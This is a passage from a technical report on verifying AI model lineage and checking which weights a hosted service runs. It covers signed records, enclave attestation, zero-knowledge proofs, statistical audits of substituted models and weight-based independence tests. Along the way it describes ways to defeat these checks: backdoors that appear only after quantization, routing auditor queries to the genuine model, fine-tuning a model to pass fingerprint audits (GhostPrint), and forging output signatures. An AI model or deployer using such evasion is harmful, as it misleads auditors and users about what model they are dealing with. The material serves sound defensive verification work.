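As with the training logs, anyone who later rewrites a record breaks the chain. A merged model has several parents, so its record has to list them all, and the verifier follows each branch. In the earlier merge example, one branch would end at the certificate and the other at the uncertified model.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) gives sample formats for a chain of signed records that runs from a Merkle root over all training documents to the weights, an optional quantization, the deployment and finally a signature on each answer. It is one person's proposal, published as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. It is not an IETF standard, and the version of 31 March 2026 was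 set to expire on 2 October 2026.

The draft's quantization record identifies the source file by hash, but its record for weights refers only to training data and has no field for a parent model. The company's fine-tune record would therefore link to the dialogues but not to the certified checkpoint, so the 4-bit copy could be traced back to the fine-tuned model but not to the certificate. Adding a parent-model field to the weights record would fix this.

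The quantization record also lists the largest error and the mean squared error that compression introduced in each layer. Sharif recommends rejecting copies whose errors exceed a limit set for the method, since an unusual error in one layer may indicate tampering. That limit would miss attacks that hide harmful behaviour until the model is quantized, which had an 88.7% success rate in research Sharif cites. An attacker can choose harmful 4-bit values first and then pick full-precision weights that round to them. The full-precision model looks harmless, and the 4-bit copy is a correct rounding of it, so every error is normal and every hash in the record is correct.

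### Who writes the records, and who reads them

In the example, the company writes its own records. Atlas, which Spoczynski and colleagues built at Intel Labs, automates the record-keeping and moves it into protected hardware. A client program inside the system of the firm that hosts the training hashes every dataset and model that enters a job, monitors the job, and hashes what comes out. The job runs in a secure enclave, and at the end the client signs a record with a key that the enclave generated. Each record also contains the hash of the record behind each input, as in the chain above.

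The records are in the C2PA format, which was first widely used to trace edits to photographs, and are stored in a modified version of Rekor. Before a later job accepts a model, Atlas checks who signed the record and whether the file matches the expected hash. It then checks the enclave's evidence of how the earlier job ran and follows the chain as far back as the verifier's policy requires.

Spoczynski and colleagues tested Atlas by fine-tuning BERT and a BGE reranker, a model that sorts search results by relevance. The training overhead stayed under 8% in every test, and most of it came from generating the records. Checking time grows in proportion to model size, and caching and parallel checks cut it by up to half. The researchers call these figures preliminary. The base models for the reranker had only about 2 billion weights, and the researchers leave support for training across many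 machines to future work.

The enclave is also poorly suited to large models, because Intel's TDX, which Atlas uses, protects work on the main processor, while large models train on graphics processors. Atlas secures the data transfer between the two, and Spoczynski and colleagues expect newer graphics processors with built-in protection to close the gap. They also leave physical attacks out of scope. That is reasonable when a company rents machines in another company's data centre, but a dishonest deployer that owns its machines can tamper with them physically.

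Signed records can also omit changes. Spoczynski and colleagues write that the log can be used to detect undeclared inputs, but this is true only of inputs that pass through a monitored job. A company could fine-tune a model on an unmonitored machine and give the result to Atlas as a new input, and the recorded history would start there. A verifier should therefore accept a chain of records only if it reaches back to the certified checkpoint.

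*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that companies use a promotion gate, a control that every model file must pass before staff may train, fine-tune or deploy with it. The supplier provides signed claims about details such as the data and code versions, the software environment and the settings. These claims refer to the hash of the exact file, so nobody can move them to another file. The gate verifies the signatures, scans the file for hidden code and then allows, quarantines or blocks it.

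In their worked example, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the model and lists what is missing. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows unexpected network connections, the gate blocks the model.

Tan and colleagues' four-page position paper reports no results yet, but they plan to measure how much the gate slows down work and how often it stops harmless files. The gate has a quarantine because they do not assume that suppliers will provide reliable signed records. Their design protects a company against its suppliers, but it does little for a verifier who distrusts the company, because the company runs the gate and sets its rules.

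### True signatures on false statements

A signature proves that whoever controls a key or account vouched for a statement, but the statement may still be false. The deployer in the earlier example who loaded an unrelated model can copy the hash `a7…` from the public certificate and sign a fine-tuning record that lists it as the input and the hash of the deployer's own model as the output. All five checks pass, because the signature is genuine, the log contains the record and the hashes match. The verifier learns only that the deployer claims its model descends from the certified checkpoint.

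A deployer's signed claim about later changes to a model has some value because it is public and dated and can't be withdrawn. Anyone who later shows it to be false also has proof of who made it. A regulator that could fine the signer might find this sufficient for low-stakes models. The claim gives weak protection when the deployer expects never to be caught, or when the harm would far exceed any fine.

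How much a verifier can check independently depends on the kind of change. Simple rounding to 4 bits gives the same file every time, so a verifier with the fine-tuned weights, the tool and its settings can repeat the step and compare hashes. Folding an adapter into the original weights and averaging two models are also arithmetic, and anyone with the files can redo them with little compute.

Hardware noise rules out such an exact comparison for fine-tuning. Liu and Sharma's step-by-step log can cover fine-tuning if the company logs a hash of the complete starting weights and the verifier compares it with the certified hash. The company would have to run the logging program during fine-tuning, so it could not produce the log afterward.

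### Proving a fine-tuning step

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the fine-tuning took place without revealing the dialogues or the weights. VeriLoRA, which Liao and colleagues presented in 2025, does this for adapters of a common kind called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, LoRA leaves $W$ as it is and trains two thin matrices, $B$ with $r$ columns and $A$ with $r$ rows, so that the layer uses

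$$W' = W + BA.$$

With $d$ = 4,096 and $r$ = 8, the company trains 65,536 numbers for a matrix that contains 16.8 million, or about 0.4%.

At each step, the company commits to the original weights, the batch of data, and the adapter before and after the update. VeriLoRA proves three calculations: the forward pass, which produces the model's predictions; the backward pass, which calculates how each number in the adapter should change; and the update itself. The commitment to the adapter at the end of one step must match the commitment at the start of the next, which links the steps into a chain.

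Training so few numbers reduces the proving work only partly, because the forward and backward passes still go through the whole original model. The largest model Liao and colleagues tested had 13 billion weights, and Llama 4 Maverick has about 30 times as many. At the two to four minutes per step that Xia and colleagues report, a short fine-tune of 1,000 steps would need 33 to 67 hours of proving for a few minutes of training. A company that updates its model every few months could accept that delay, but a fine-tune of 100,000 steps would need four and a half to nine months.

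The proof also has to be linked to the signed records. Proof systems of this kind commit to a whole-number version of the weights, using a different construction from SHA-256, so the commitment doesn't match the `a7…` hash in the certificate. A trusted party who holds the certified file has to compute both values once and sign a statement that both came from that file. The best time to do this is when the verifier issues the certificate.

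A correct proof covers the training procedure but gives little evidence about the content of the data. A company could fine-tune on texts the certificate had ruled out and still truthfully prove every step. The verifier would need further evidence about the committed dialogues, such as an inspection by a trusted party.

### How complete the records are in practice

All of these methods depend on companies being willing to keep records. The largest public source of evidence on this willingness is Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Uploaders there can name the model they started from and say whether they fine-tuned, merged or quantized it, or trained an adapter, but they don't have to. The entry identifies the parent model by name, not by hash, so it doesn't show which version they used.

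Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, used this kind of metadata to study the family trees of 1.86 million models. Child models tended to have shorter descriptions than their parents, with more templates and automatically generated text. Licences drifted towards more permissive terms, often in violation of the parent's licence. So information is lost even when the uploader names a parent, and a tree built from declared parents omits undeclared ones. Other researchers try to fill these gaps by reconstructing family trees from the models' weights.

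Commercial models have similar gaps. Outsiders read the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, a language model from the Japanese company Rakuten, and discovered that it was built on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3. These files specify which architecture the loading software should build. They are weak evidence on their own, since a company can train new weights in DeepSeek's published design, and anyone can edit an unsigned text file, including a developer who wants to hide a model's origin.

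Outsiders had even less information about the origin of Composer 2, the proprietary coding model in the programming tool Cursor. Its maker, Anysphere, built it on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a joint report on 20 November 2026, the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China said the origin "became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The committees also cite Anysphere's own technical report for the link, so the company did put it in writing. Since the Kimi K2.5 weights are public, Anysphere could have identified the exact parent file by its hash when it launched Composer 2.

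Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has since told the committees it will explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of "geopolitical risk". This suggests why a company might prefer not to mention such a parent model.

The chairmen of the two committees, both Republicans, opened the investigation in April 2026 with document requests to Anysphere, Airbnb and the delivery company DoorDash. Their first finding is that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but much of this use is hard to track because anyone can download the weights without a contract. Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor had a commercial agreement with one. The foreword warns that companies can have a model "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without disclosing where it came from.

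Usage statistics miss much of this. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, 60% of American traffic in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Even so, the committees warn that such figures could "drastically understate" the use of Chinese models because they leave out companies that run models on their own machines (Uren, 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*).

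The case studies show that a company can track the models it uses internally if it chooses to. DoorDash counted 25 Chinese model families that it had approved and put to more than trivial use, which it defined as at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It also told the committees that it validates model files with cryptographic hashes. This protects DoorDash against a corrupted or swapped download, but gives its customers no evidence of what the company runs. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, including a fine-tuned one that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. The hash of a fine-tuned model no longer matches anything that Alibaba published.

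The report's 12 recommendations include a standard for model provenance and an AI bill of materials, which lists an AI system's components. It also recommends keeping Chinese-developed models out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure and, with narrow exceptions, out of federal systems and contract work.

A ban of that kind depends on knowing which products descend from a Chinese model, and it gives vendors a reason to hide that descent. A bill of materials is the vendor's own declaration. Sharif points out that the two common formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, document lineage without cryptographic verification. Tan and colleagues would bundle a CycloneDX bill of materials with signatures. The signatures would identify the person responsible for a false declaration but would not reveal a parent model the vendor had left out.

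The Trump administration is considering a lighter measure that would require companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* carries the Reuters report, which is based on three unnamed people. It was unclear whether the idea was gaining support. Such a requirement would have covered Composer 2, but officials would still need a way to catch companies that didn't disclose.

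## How can an outsider check which weights a hosted service is running?

The last record in a signed chain names a file and a service, but only the provider vouches that the service runs that file. The recorded hash would match the file on the provider's disk even if the service used a different one to produce its answers. Users see only the output text, so a provider can charge for an expensive model while running a cheaper one.

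*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) studied shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. About 45.8% of endpoints (addresses at which a service offers one model) failed a check of the model's identity, according to Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), who cite the study in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 answered like GLM-4-9B, a model with only 9 billion weights.

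Zhang and colleagues call it substitution when a provider swaps the model on every request, and dilution when it swaps only a fraction $\epsilon$ of them. If $P$ is the distribution of answers from the advertised model and $R$ that of the cheaper one, users receive answers from

$$Q_\epsilon = (1-\epsilon)P + \epsilon R.$$

An outsider can compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model, send questions chosen so that any change in the weights alters the answers, or demand evidence with each answer of which weights produced it. The last option needs the provider's cooperation.

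### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

Language models usually pick each token at random from a list of likely ones, so even a service running the certified weights rarely gives the same answer twice. An auditor therefore has to compare a sample of the service's answers with a sample from a trusted copy of the model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) does this with a two-sample test, whose null hypothesis is that both sets of answers come from the same distribution.

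The auditor sends the same prompts to both, several times each. Let $k(y,y')$ be the number of positions at which two answers have the same token. The test statistic is

$$\mathbb E[k(y_P,y'_P)] + \mathbb E[k(y_Q,y'_Q)] - 2\,\mathbb E[k(y_P,y_Q)],$$

where $y_P$ and $y'_P$ are answers from the copy and $y_Q$ and $y'_Q$ are answers from the service. If the model is the same, an answer from the copy resembles an answer from the service as much as it resembles another from the copy, and the statistic is close to zero. To see how large it gets by chance, the auditor shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and recalculates it. The test flags the service if the real value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones, which sets the false-alarm rate at 5%.

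Gao and colleagues tested whether altered copies of a model can be detected from their answers. They asked five models of 7 to 70 billion weights to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia text. With ten answers per snippet, the test's median power (its probability of catching a real difference) was 77.4% against copies with compressed weights or a watermark. It had much less power to tell 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic. It also caught a fine-tune of Llama 3 8B more than half the time after 42 training steps, even when the model was fine-tuned on computer code and tested on Wikipedia text. So a change missing from a signed record may still be detectable from the model's ordinary answers.

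A test in the summer of 2024 covered 31 endpoints on which nine companies offered four Llama models, at a cost of under $1 per endpoint. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, while chance alone would produce one or two false alarms. Some were further from Meta's weights than a different model would have been.

A provider might notice an auditor who asks the same question ten times, and answer with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid the repetition. The auditor takes ordinary questions from real chat logs, asks the service each one once, and asks a local copy of the model 100 times. Each answer gets a score that reflects how far down the copy's list of likely next tokens its words were. The service's answer to question $i$, with score $s_i$, then gets a rank among the $m$ local scores $s_{ij}$:

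$$r_i = \frac1m\Big(\#\{j: s_{ij}<s_i\} + U_i\cdot\#\{j: s_{ij}=s_i\}\Big),$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service runs the same model, the ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A standard test of uniformity, the Cramér–von Mises test, measures how far they depart from that.

Zhu and colleagues tried their rank test on models of 2 to 11 billion weights, with 100 questions per audit. They averaged its power (the chance of detecting a swap) over every share of swapped answers from none to all. For 4-bit copies, the average was 0.39 for Gemma 2 9B, 0.59 for Mistral 7B and 0.64 for Llama 3.2 3B. The equality test of Gao and colleagues averaged 0.21, 0.50 and 0.63 with the same number of answers from the service. For 8-bit copies of Gemma and Mistral, the rank test averaged 0.05, no better than chance. It was far better at detecting a hidden system prompt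 (instructions that the provider adds to every request) meant to switch off the model's safety training, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

### What counts as an honest difference

The same weights can give different answers for legitimate reasons. A provider may compute with fewer bits, change the temperature (how randomly the model picks words), exclude unlikely words, penalize repetition, or add a system prompt. Providers don't document most of these choices. Zhu and colleagues found that one Hugging Face service dropped the space at the start of every Mistral answer, which alone made the equality test flag the service every time. After they put the space back, the test flagged it 21% of the time.

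A test whose null hypothesis is exact equality therefore flags honest providers. The auditor can instead use a composite null hypothesis, which treats the service as honest if its answers match those of the certified weights under at least one configuration in a set $C$ of legitimate configurations. This set plays the same role as the tolerance in an identity test, and the auditor has to decide what goes into it.

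Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, build their test around this idea. They run each answer through the claimed model and calculate how surprising it is:

$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \big(s_t(T)-H_t(T)\big)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}.$$

Here $s_t$ is the surprise at token $t$ (minus the log of its probability at temperature $T$), and $H_t$ and $\sigma_t^2$ are the mean and variance of the surprise under the model's distribution at that token. An honest change of settings shifts the scores of all answers together, whereas a substitute model leaves a few answers with unusual scores at any temperature. The auditor therefore picks the temperature at which the scores sum to about zero, which removes most of the common shift, and counts the answers that still score above 3.

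The auditor sets the limit by generating answers locally under 16 to 19 configurations. For each one, the auditor finds the count that honest audits exceed only 5% of the time, and the largest of these counts becomes the limit. With short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the limit was 7 out of 200. Across 26 honest endpoints serving that model or Gemma-4-31B, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%.

The test's results depend on which configurations $C$ includes. If $C$ had left out repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. $C$ has no configuration that covers one provider's own system prompt, and the test flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones. $C$ does include compressed weights, so 4-bit endpoints nearly always passed on short answers, though some often failed on long ones. A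 verifier whose certificate doesn't cover 4-bit copies would have to remove them from $C$ and accept more false alarms against honest providers.

An auditor can also ask questions whose answers hardly depend on the settings. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses facts at the edge of a model's knowledge. Most models get common facts right, and on very obscure ones a model gives inconsistent answers. In between are numerical questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one that other models don't share. The auditor collects a few hundred such questions by querying the official service, then measures how often that service's new answers differ from its earlier ones. A suspect service fails if its answers differ from those earlier ones significantly more often.

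Among 16 commercial models, this test caught all 155 swaps for a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a swap. Fang and colleagues then compared it with their own adaptations of other tests, on five models under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents. Their test caught all 60 swaps and raised no false alarms in 30 trials without a swap. The equality test also caught all 60 swaps but raised alarms in 29 of the 30 trials without one. Most of those 29 alarms are false only as evidence of a swap, because a new system prompt does change the distribution of answers, which is what the equality test looks for.

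Fang and colleagues' test is unaffected by system prompts and temperature, but it may also miss changes that matter for a certificate. All 155 swaps in its evaluation were between separate commercial models. A light fine-tune on forbidden texts would probably leave most of the model's half-remembered facts in place, so the test might not detect it.

The choice of reference matters even more. Fang and colleagues compare a reseller with the developer's official service, because outsiders don't have the weights of models such as Claude or GPT-5.4. In their field audit of 28 reseller endpoints, seven failed, two of them near the threshold. Six of the seven claimed to serve Claude models. But if the developer had replaced the certified weights, an honest reseller would still match the official service and pass. To catch that, someone the verifier trusts has to hold the certified checkpoint and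 generate the reference answers from it.

### The cost of catching partial swaps

Dilution is cheap for the provider and expensive for the auditor. Suppose that each answer gets a score with a standard deviation of one, and that the substitute's answers score one higher on average. If the provider swaps a share $\epsilon$ of requests, the average over $n$ answers rises by only $\epsilon$, while chance moves it by about $1/\sqrt n$. A test with 5% false alarms flags averages above $1.645/\sqrt n$. To miss no more than 5% of swaps, the rise must exceed that limit by another $1.645/\sqrt n$, so

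$$n = \left(\frac{1.645+1.645}{\epsilon}\right)^2 \approx \frac{10.8}{\epsilon^2}.$$

If the host sends a tenth as many requests to a substitute model, the auditor needs a hundred times as many answers to detect it. The auditor needs fewer answers if the substitute sometimes gives ones that the genuine model would almost never give, which Zhang and colleagues call tells. If the host swaps a share $\epsilon$ of requests and a share $q$ of the substitute's answers are tells, the probability of seeing none in $m$ answers is $(1-\epsilon q)^m$, so the auditor needs only about $\ln(1/\delta)/(\epsilon q)$ answers to keep the risk of a miss below $\delta$. The table assumes $q$ = 50% and $\delta$ = 5%.

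| Share of requests swapped | Answers needed, test on averages | Answers needed, test on tells | Highest tell rate the genuine model may have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11 | 6 | 1 in 120 |
| 10% | about 1,080 | 60 | 1 in 1,200 |
| 1% | about 108,000 | 600 | 1 in 12,000 |

In the last column, a single tell is enough to flag the service, so tells must be rare enough in the genuine model's answers to keep false alarms below 5%. The savings therefore depend on collecting many reference answers from the genuine model. To confirm that it produces a tell less than once in 12,000 answers, the auditor needs about 36,000 reference answers without one. That is practical with a local copy, but expensive if every reference answer has to come from a paid service. If the substitute closely resembles the genuine model, there may be no clear tells, and the auditor has to use the first column of numbers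 instead.

Zhang and colleagues' method, IRIS, identifies models by asking them for random digits or strings. Models are poor at randomness, and each is skewed in its own way. A classifier learns these patterns from labelled samples, and a small pilot determines how many questions the audit needs. Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on pairs of 17 commercial models, mixing real answers to imitate a dishonest service. With 80 questions and 30% of requests swapped, it caught 85% of the cases at a false-alarm rate of 1.7%, and estimated the swapped share to within about 4 percentage points. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs, many of them closely related models, that were too hard to tell apart. Fang and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 4 in 16 for IRIS even with unchanged settings, so the 1.7% may not carry over to other setups.

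Mei and colleagues' count of odd answers works on the same principle. With 200 questions and 10% of requests swapped, it detected the swap at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of substitute and test conditions. The equality and rank tests never detected a swap on short answers once Mei and colleagues calibrated them for the same range of honest settings. The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model, Qwen3.6-27B. It went undetected at least 93% of the time when it was served from the developer's own platform and gave long answers, even when it handled a quarter of the requests and the auditor asked 400 questions.

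| Test | What the auditor needs | Tried on | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Answers from a trusted copy | Five models, 7 to 70 billion weights | Median 77%, all requests altered, 250 answers | Set at 5% |
| Zhu and colleagues | The weights | Models of 2 to 11 billion weights | 39 to 64% for 4-bit copies, averaged over swapped shares, 100 answers | 6 to 9% between two kinds of processor |
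| Fang and colleagues | The official service | 16 commercial models | All 155 full swaps | 0 of 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Answers from a trusted service | 17 commercial models | 85% at 30% swapped, 80 answers, without the hardest pairs | 1.7% |
| Mei and colleagues | The weights | Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B | 33 to 100% at 10% swapped, 200 answers, main substitutes | At most 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints |

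All of these figures depend on the provider treating the auditor like any other customer. A provider could recognize requests for random digits and send them to the genuine model. Ordinary-looking questions make this harder, but a provider that knows which accounts belong to the auditor can route requests by account instead. Zhang and colleagues also cite GhostPrint, research that fine-tuned a weaker model to pass fingerprint audits as a better one. A passed test is therefore weaker evidence than a failed one. *Real Money, Fake Models* similarly notes that the equality test covers only the samples examined and does not certify faithful service.

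### Questions that react to any change in the weights

An auditor who holds the certified weights can choose questions for their sensitivity. For a small change $\delta$ in the weights $W$, the output on an input $x$ changes by about

$$f(W+\delta,x)-f(W,x)\approx J(x)\,\delta,$$

where $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output with respect to every weight. Sensitive-sample fingerprinting, published in 2019, searches for inputs that make these derivatives large. The auditor records the correct outputs, sends the inputs to the service later, and treats a different output as a sign that somebody changed the weights.

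The method suits networks that return numbers, but chat services return words, and a small change in a probability rarely changes a word. B3IT, one of two 2026 successors that Zhang and colleagues mention, avoids this problem by using border inputs, which are prompts after which two next tokens are almost equally likely. If $g$ is the gap between the two tokens' raw scores, then at temperature $T$ the model picks the higher-scoring one with probability $1/(1+e^{-g/T})$, which is 50% at a tie. If slight fine-tuning moves the gap from 0 to 0.01, the probability rises only to 50.2% at a temperature of 1, but to 99.995% at a temperature of 0.001. At the lower temperature, a few repeated requests reveal the change.

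The other successor, Log Probability Tracking, follows the average log-probability of a single token, so it needs a service that reports probabilities.

This sensitivity makes the method unreliable for identifying weights, since new processors or updated serving software could also break a tie. It is better suited to monitoring. An auditor who has already established which weights a service runs can keep querying border inputs and repeat the fuller test if the outputs change. These queries could have alerted outsiders that the name Mythos Preview covered two checkpoints, but they could not have shown which was better.

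The auditor also depends on the service to apply the low temperature. In Mei and colleagues' tests, 6 of 36 endpoints ignored the temperature setting. The questions must stay secret, because a provider that knows them can store the right answers.

### A signature in the output probabilities

Some services return token probabilities along with the text, and these carry a mark that training leaves without anyone adding it. Near the end of their computation, nearly all language models scale the internal state to a fixed length, which places it on a sphere in $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the model's width. A final matrix then converts the state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, which stretches and rotates the sphere into an ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) use that ellipse to identify the model in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*.

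To check an output, the auditor undoes the multiplication by the model's final matrix and measures the length of the result. After rescaling, that length should be exactly one if the output lies on the model's ellipse. In tests with Olmo 2, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and GPT-oss, outputs were closer to their own model's ellipse than to any other by several orders of magnitude. The check also distinguished Olmo 2's final checkpoint from the one before it. It works on a single generated token and needs neither the prompt nor most of the weights.

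To forge the signature, someone without the weights would have to reconstruct the ellipse from the service's outputs. An ellipse in $d$ dimensions has $d(d+3)/2$ unknowns, about 2,100 for $d$ = 64 and 8.4 million for $d$ = 4,096. Because each request reveals only a few probabilities, the number of requests grows as $d^3\log d$, and the computing time for the fit grows as $d^6$. Finlayson and colleagues reconstructed the ellipse for a model with a million weights and $d$ = 64. At $d$ = 4,096 the fit would take about 70 billion times as much computation. They call the signature forgery-resistant rather than unforgeable because they cannot rule out a shortcut. The difficulty of forging it also grows much more slowly with size than the difficulty of breaking a cryptographic key.

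A dishonest deployer usually has the certified weights, however, and therefore the ellipse. It can run a cheaper model and adjust the reported probabilities until they lie on that ellipse. The signature therefore protects only against resellers who never had the weights, and only for closed models. It also covers only the final scaling and matrix, so a deployer can freeze those and retrain every other layer on forbidden data without changing the signature.

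If the provider cooperates, an auditor can plant a signature in the model's output. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which a trusted auditor gives each model a secret list of favoured words and trains an adapter that makes the model use them slightly more often. The provider switches on the adapter only for the reasoning summary, the short explanation that some services show beside an answer. The auditor counts the favoured words in the summary and compares the count with the normal range for the claimed model. The scheme leaves answers almost unchanged, but a provider could still pass the test by writing the summary with the certified model and the answer with another.

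### Proving each answer

A zero-knowledge proof of inference shows that a particular answer came from running committed weights on a particular question. If a trusted party has linked the commitment to the hash in the certificate, a valid proof shows that the provider ran the certified weights for that answer.

Xia and colleagues collect the current proving times, which come from different hardware and security levels.

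| System | Model | Reported time to prove |
|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 803 seconds to process a 2,048-token prompt once |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | 21.8 seconds per inference |
| DeepProve | GPT-2, 124 million weights | Up to 174 tokens per minute |
| zkAgent | GPT-2 | About 0.3 seconds per generated token |
| Attestable | Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 53 tokens per second |

The system in the last row is about 18 times as fast as DeepProve even though its model is 250 times as large, but it ran on an Nvidia H100 and DeepProve ran on ordinary server processors. Its speed figure comes from the vendor's blog post, and nobody has peer-reviewed it. The other systems are still far too slow for a live chat with a large model.

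If a provider must be able to prove any answer it has already given, an auditor can ask for proofs of a random sample instead of every answer. If the provider used different weights for 1% of its answers, a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one that it cannot prove. If it used them for 10%, a sample of 29 is enough. The statistical test on averages needed about 108,000 answers to detect a 1% share and 1,080 to detect a 10% share. At zkLLM's speed, 299 proofs for a 13-billion-weight model would take about 67 hours, which a company could manage in a periodic audit.

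The proof must also cover the random choice of words. Almost any text has some small probability under almost any model, so a provider free to choose the random numbers afterwards could find some that make the certified model appear to produce the substitute's answer. The rules must fix those numbers before the question arrives. The service must also run the same whole-number version of the weights that the proof uses, or an honest provider's answers will sometimes fail the check.

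Some forms of evidence take less computation than a proof but don't give its mathematical certainty. Xia and colleagues mention activation fingerprints, which are derived from a model's intermediate results. A provider could send one with each answer, and an auditor with the weights could recompute it and compare. Xia and colleagues also mention replicated execution, in which several providers run the same request and a referee settles disagreements. This works if at least one provider is honest.

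### Hardware that measures the weights

Secure enclaves can attest to answers at close to normal speed because the processor does the ordinary computation and only adds a signed statement about it.

1. The processor hashes the serving program as it loads it into the enclave.
2. The program hashes the weight file before using it, and creates a signing key that never leaves the enclave.
3. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash, the weights' hash and the matching public key. It signs with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
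4. The user's software checks the manufacturer's signature and compares the weights' hash with `c9…` in the deployment record.
5. From then on, the user accepts only answers signed with the enclave's key.

The fifth step prevents the provider from showing a genuine report from one machine and answering from another. A swapped answer would have no valid signature, so dilution fails however few answers the provider swaps, and the auditor needs no statistics. This holds only if users or their software check the signatures.

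In this design, the chip attests to the program, and the program attests to the weights. A program could hash the certified file and then load an adapter on top, and only reading its code would reveal this. Someone therefore has to inspect the source code, build the program from it and confirm that the hash matches the one in the report, then repeat the process for each software update.

Xia and colleagues point out that the guarantee depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer and the enclave's design. Physical tampering, which Atlas leaves out of scope, is also a risk here.

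For closed models, attestation has an advantage over comparing answers because the developer can show that its service runs the file with the certified hash without giving anyone a copy of the weights to compare against.

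## Can a model's weights reveal which model it came from?

Attestation shows which file a service runs, but the evidence that a fine-tuned file came from the certified checkpoint is still the company's signed record, which may be false. Anyone with access to both weight files can check this by comparing the weights, because fine-tuning leaves most of them close to their pre-trained values. The comparison works for any downloadable model, including the many on Hugging Face whose uploaders name no parent, and for closed models whose developers give an auditor access to the weights.

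### Why later training leaves the structure in place

Training starts from random weights. Each layer contains thousands of hidden units, and each unit multiplies the layer's input by its own row of weights and adds up the results. All units in a layer have the same design, so the random starting weights determine whether unit 17 or unit 5,000 ends up responding to closing brackets. Pre-training then builds on these initial differences. Two runs on the same data from different starting weights may end up with similar abilities, but they distribute them differently across the units.

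Cosine similarity is 1 when two rows point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. For two unrelated random rows of 4,096 numbers, it is typically within about 0.016 of zero. Fine-tuning starts from the arrangement of units that pre-training left. It is usually much shorter than pre-training and takes small steps, and the model can already do most of what the new task needs. The updates therefore adjust the rows without reassigning the units' roles.

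In *modelDNA*, Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) measured how little a model's weights change after fine-tuning or 4-bit quantization. One fine-tune of Llama 2 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 to its parent. A 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B scored 0.998 against the original, while an unrelated model of the same shape scored 0.003.

### A test with exact p-values

A score of 0.998 is easy to interpret, but after heavy retraining a verifier may see something closer to zero and needs to know how often unrelated models score as high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, answer this with a statistical test. (They are a different group from the Zhu and Ye team behind the rank test for hosted services.)

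The test's null hypothesis is that the two models are independent, written $\theta_1 \perp \theta_2$. Only the starting weights are treated as random. Everything else, including the data, its order and the settings, belongs to a fixed procedure $A$ that turns starting weights $\theta^0$ into final weights $A(\theta^0)$. Two models with independent starting weights therefore count as independent even if they were trained on the same data.

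The test uses the fact that the order of hidden units is arbitrary. In many language models, part of each layer computes

$$f(x) = D\big(\sigma(Gx)\odot Ux\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple function applied to each number and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each hidden unit owns one row of $G$, one row of $U$ and one column of $D$. Moving all three to another position changes nothing in the output.

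The p-value is exact under two assumptions about the first model. Its starting weights must be equally likely in any order, which is true of standard random initialization. Training must treat all positions alike, so that shuffling the units before training gives the same result as shuffling them afterwards, that is, $\pi(A(\theta^0)) = A(\pi(\theta^0))$ for any reordering $\pi$. Common training algorithms satisfy this, but one that set each unit's learning rate by its position would not.

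Under these assumptions, a shuffled copy of the first model is a model that training was equally likely to produce. If the second model is unrelated, the true order has no reason to fit it better than a shuffled one. If the second model is a fine-tune, unit 17 still resembles unit 17, and shuffling destroys the match. The verifier measures how similar the two models are, makes $T$ shuffled copies of the first, measures how similar each copy is to the second model, and calculates

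$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of copies at least as similar as the original}}{T+1}.$$

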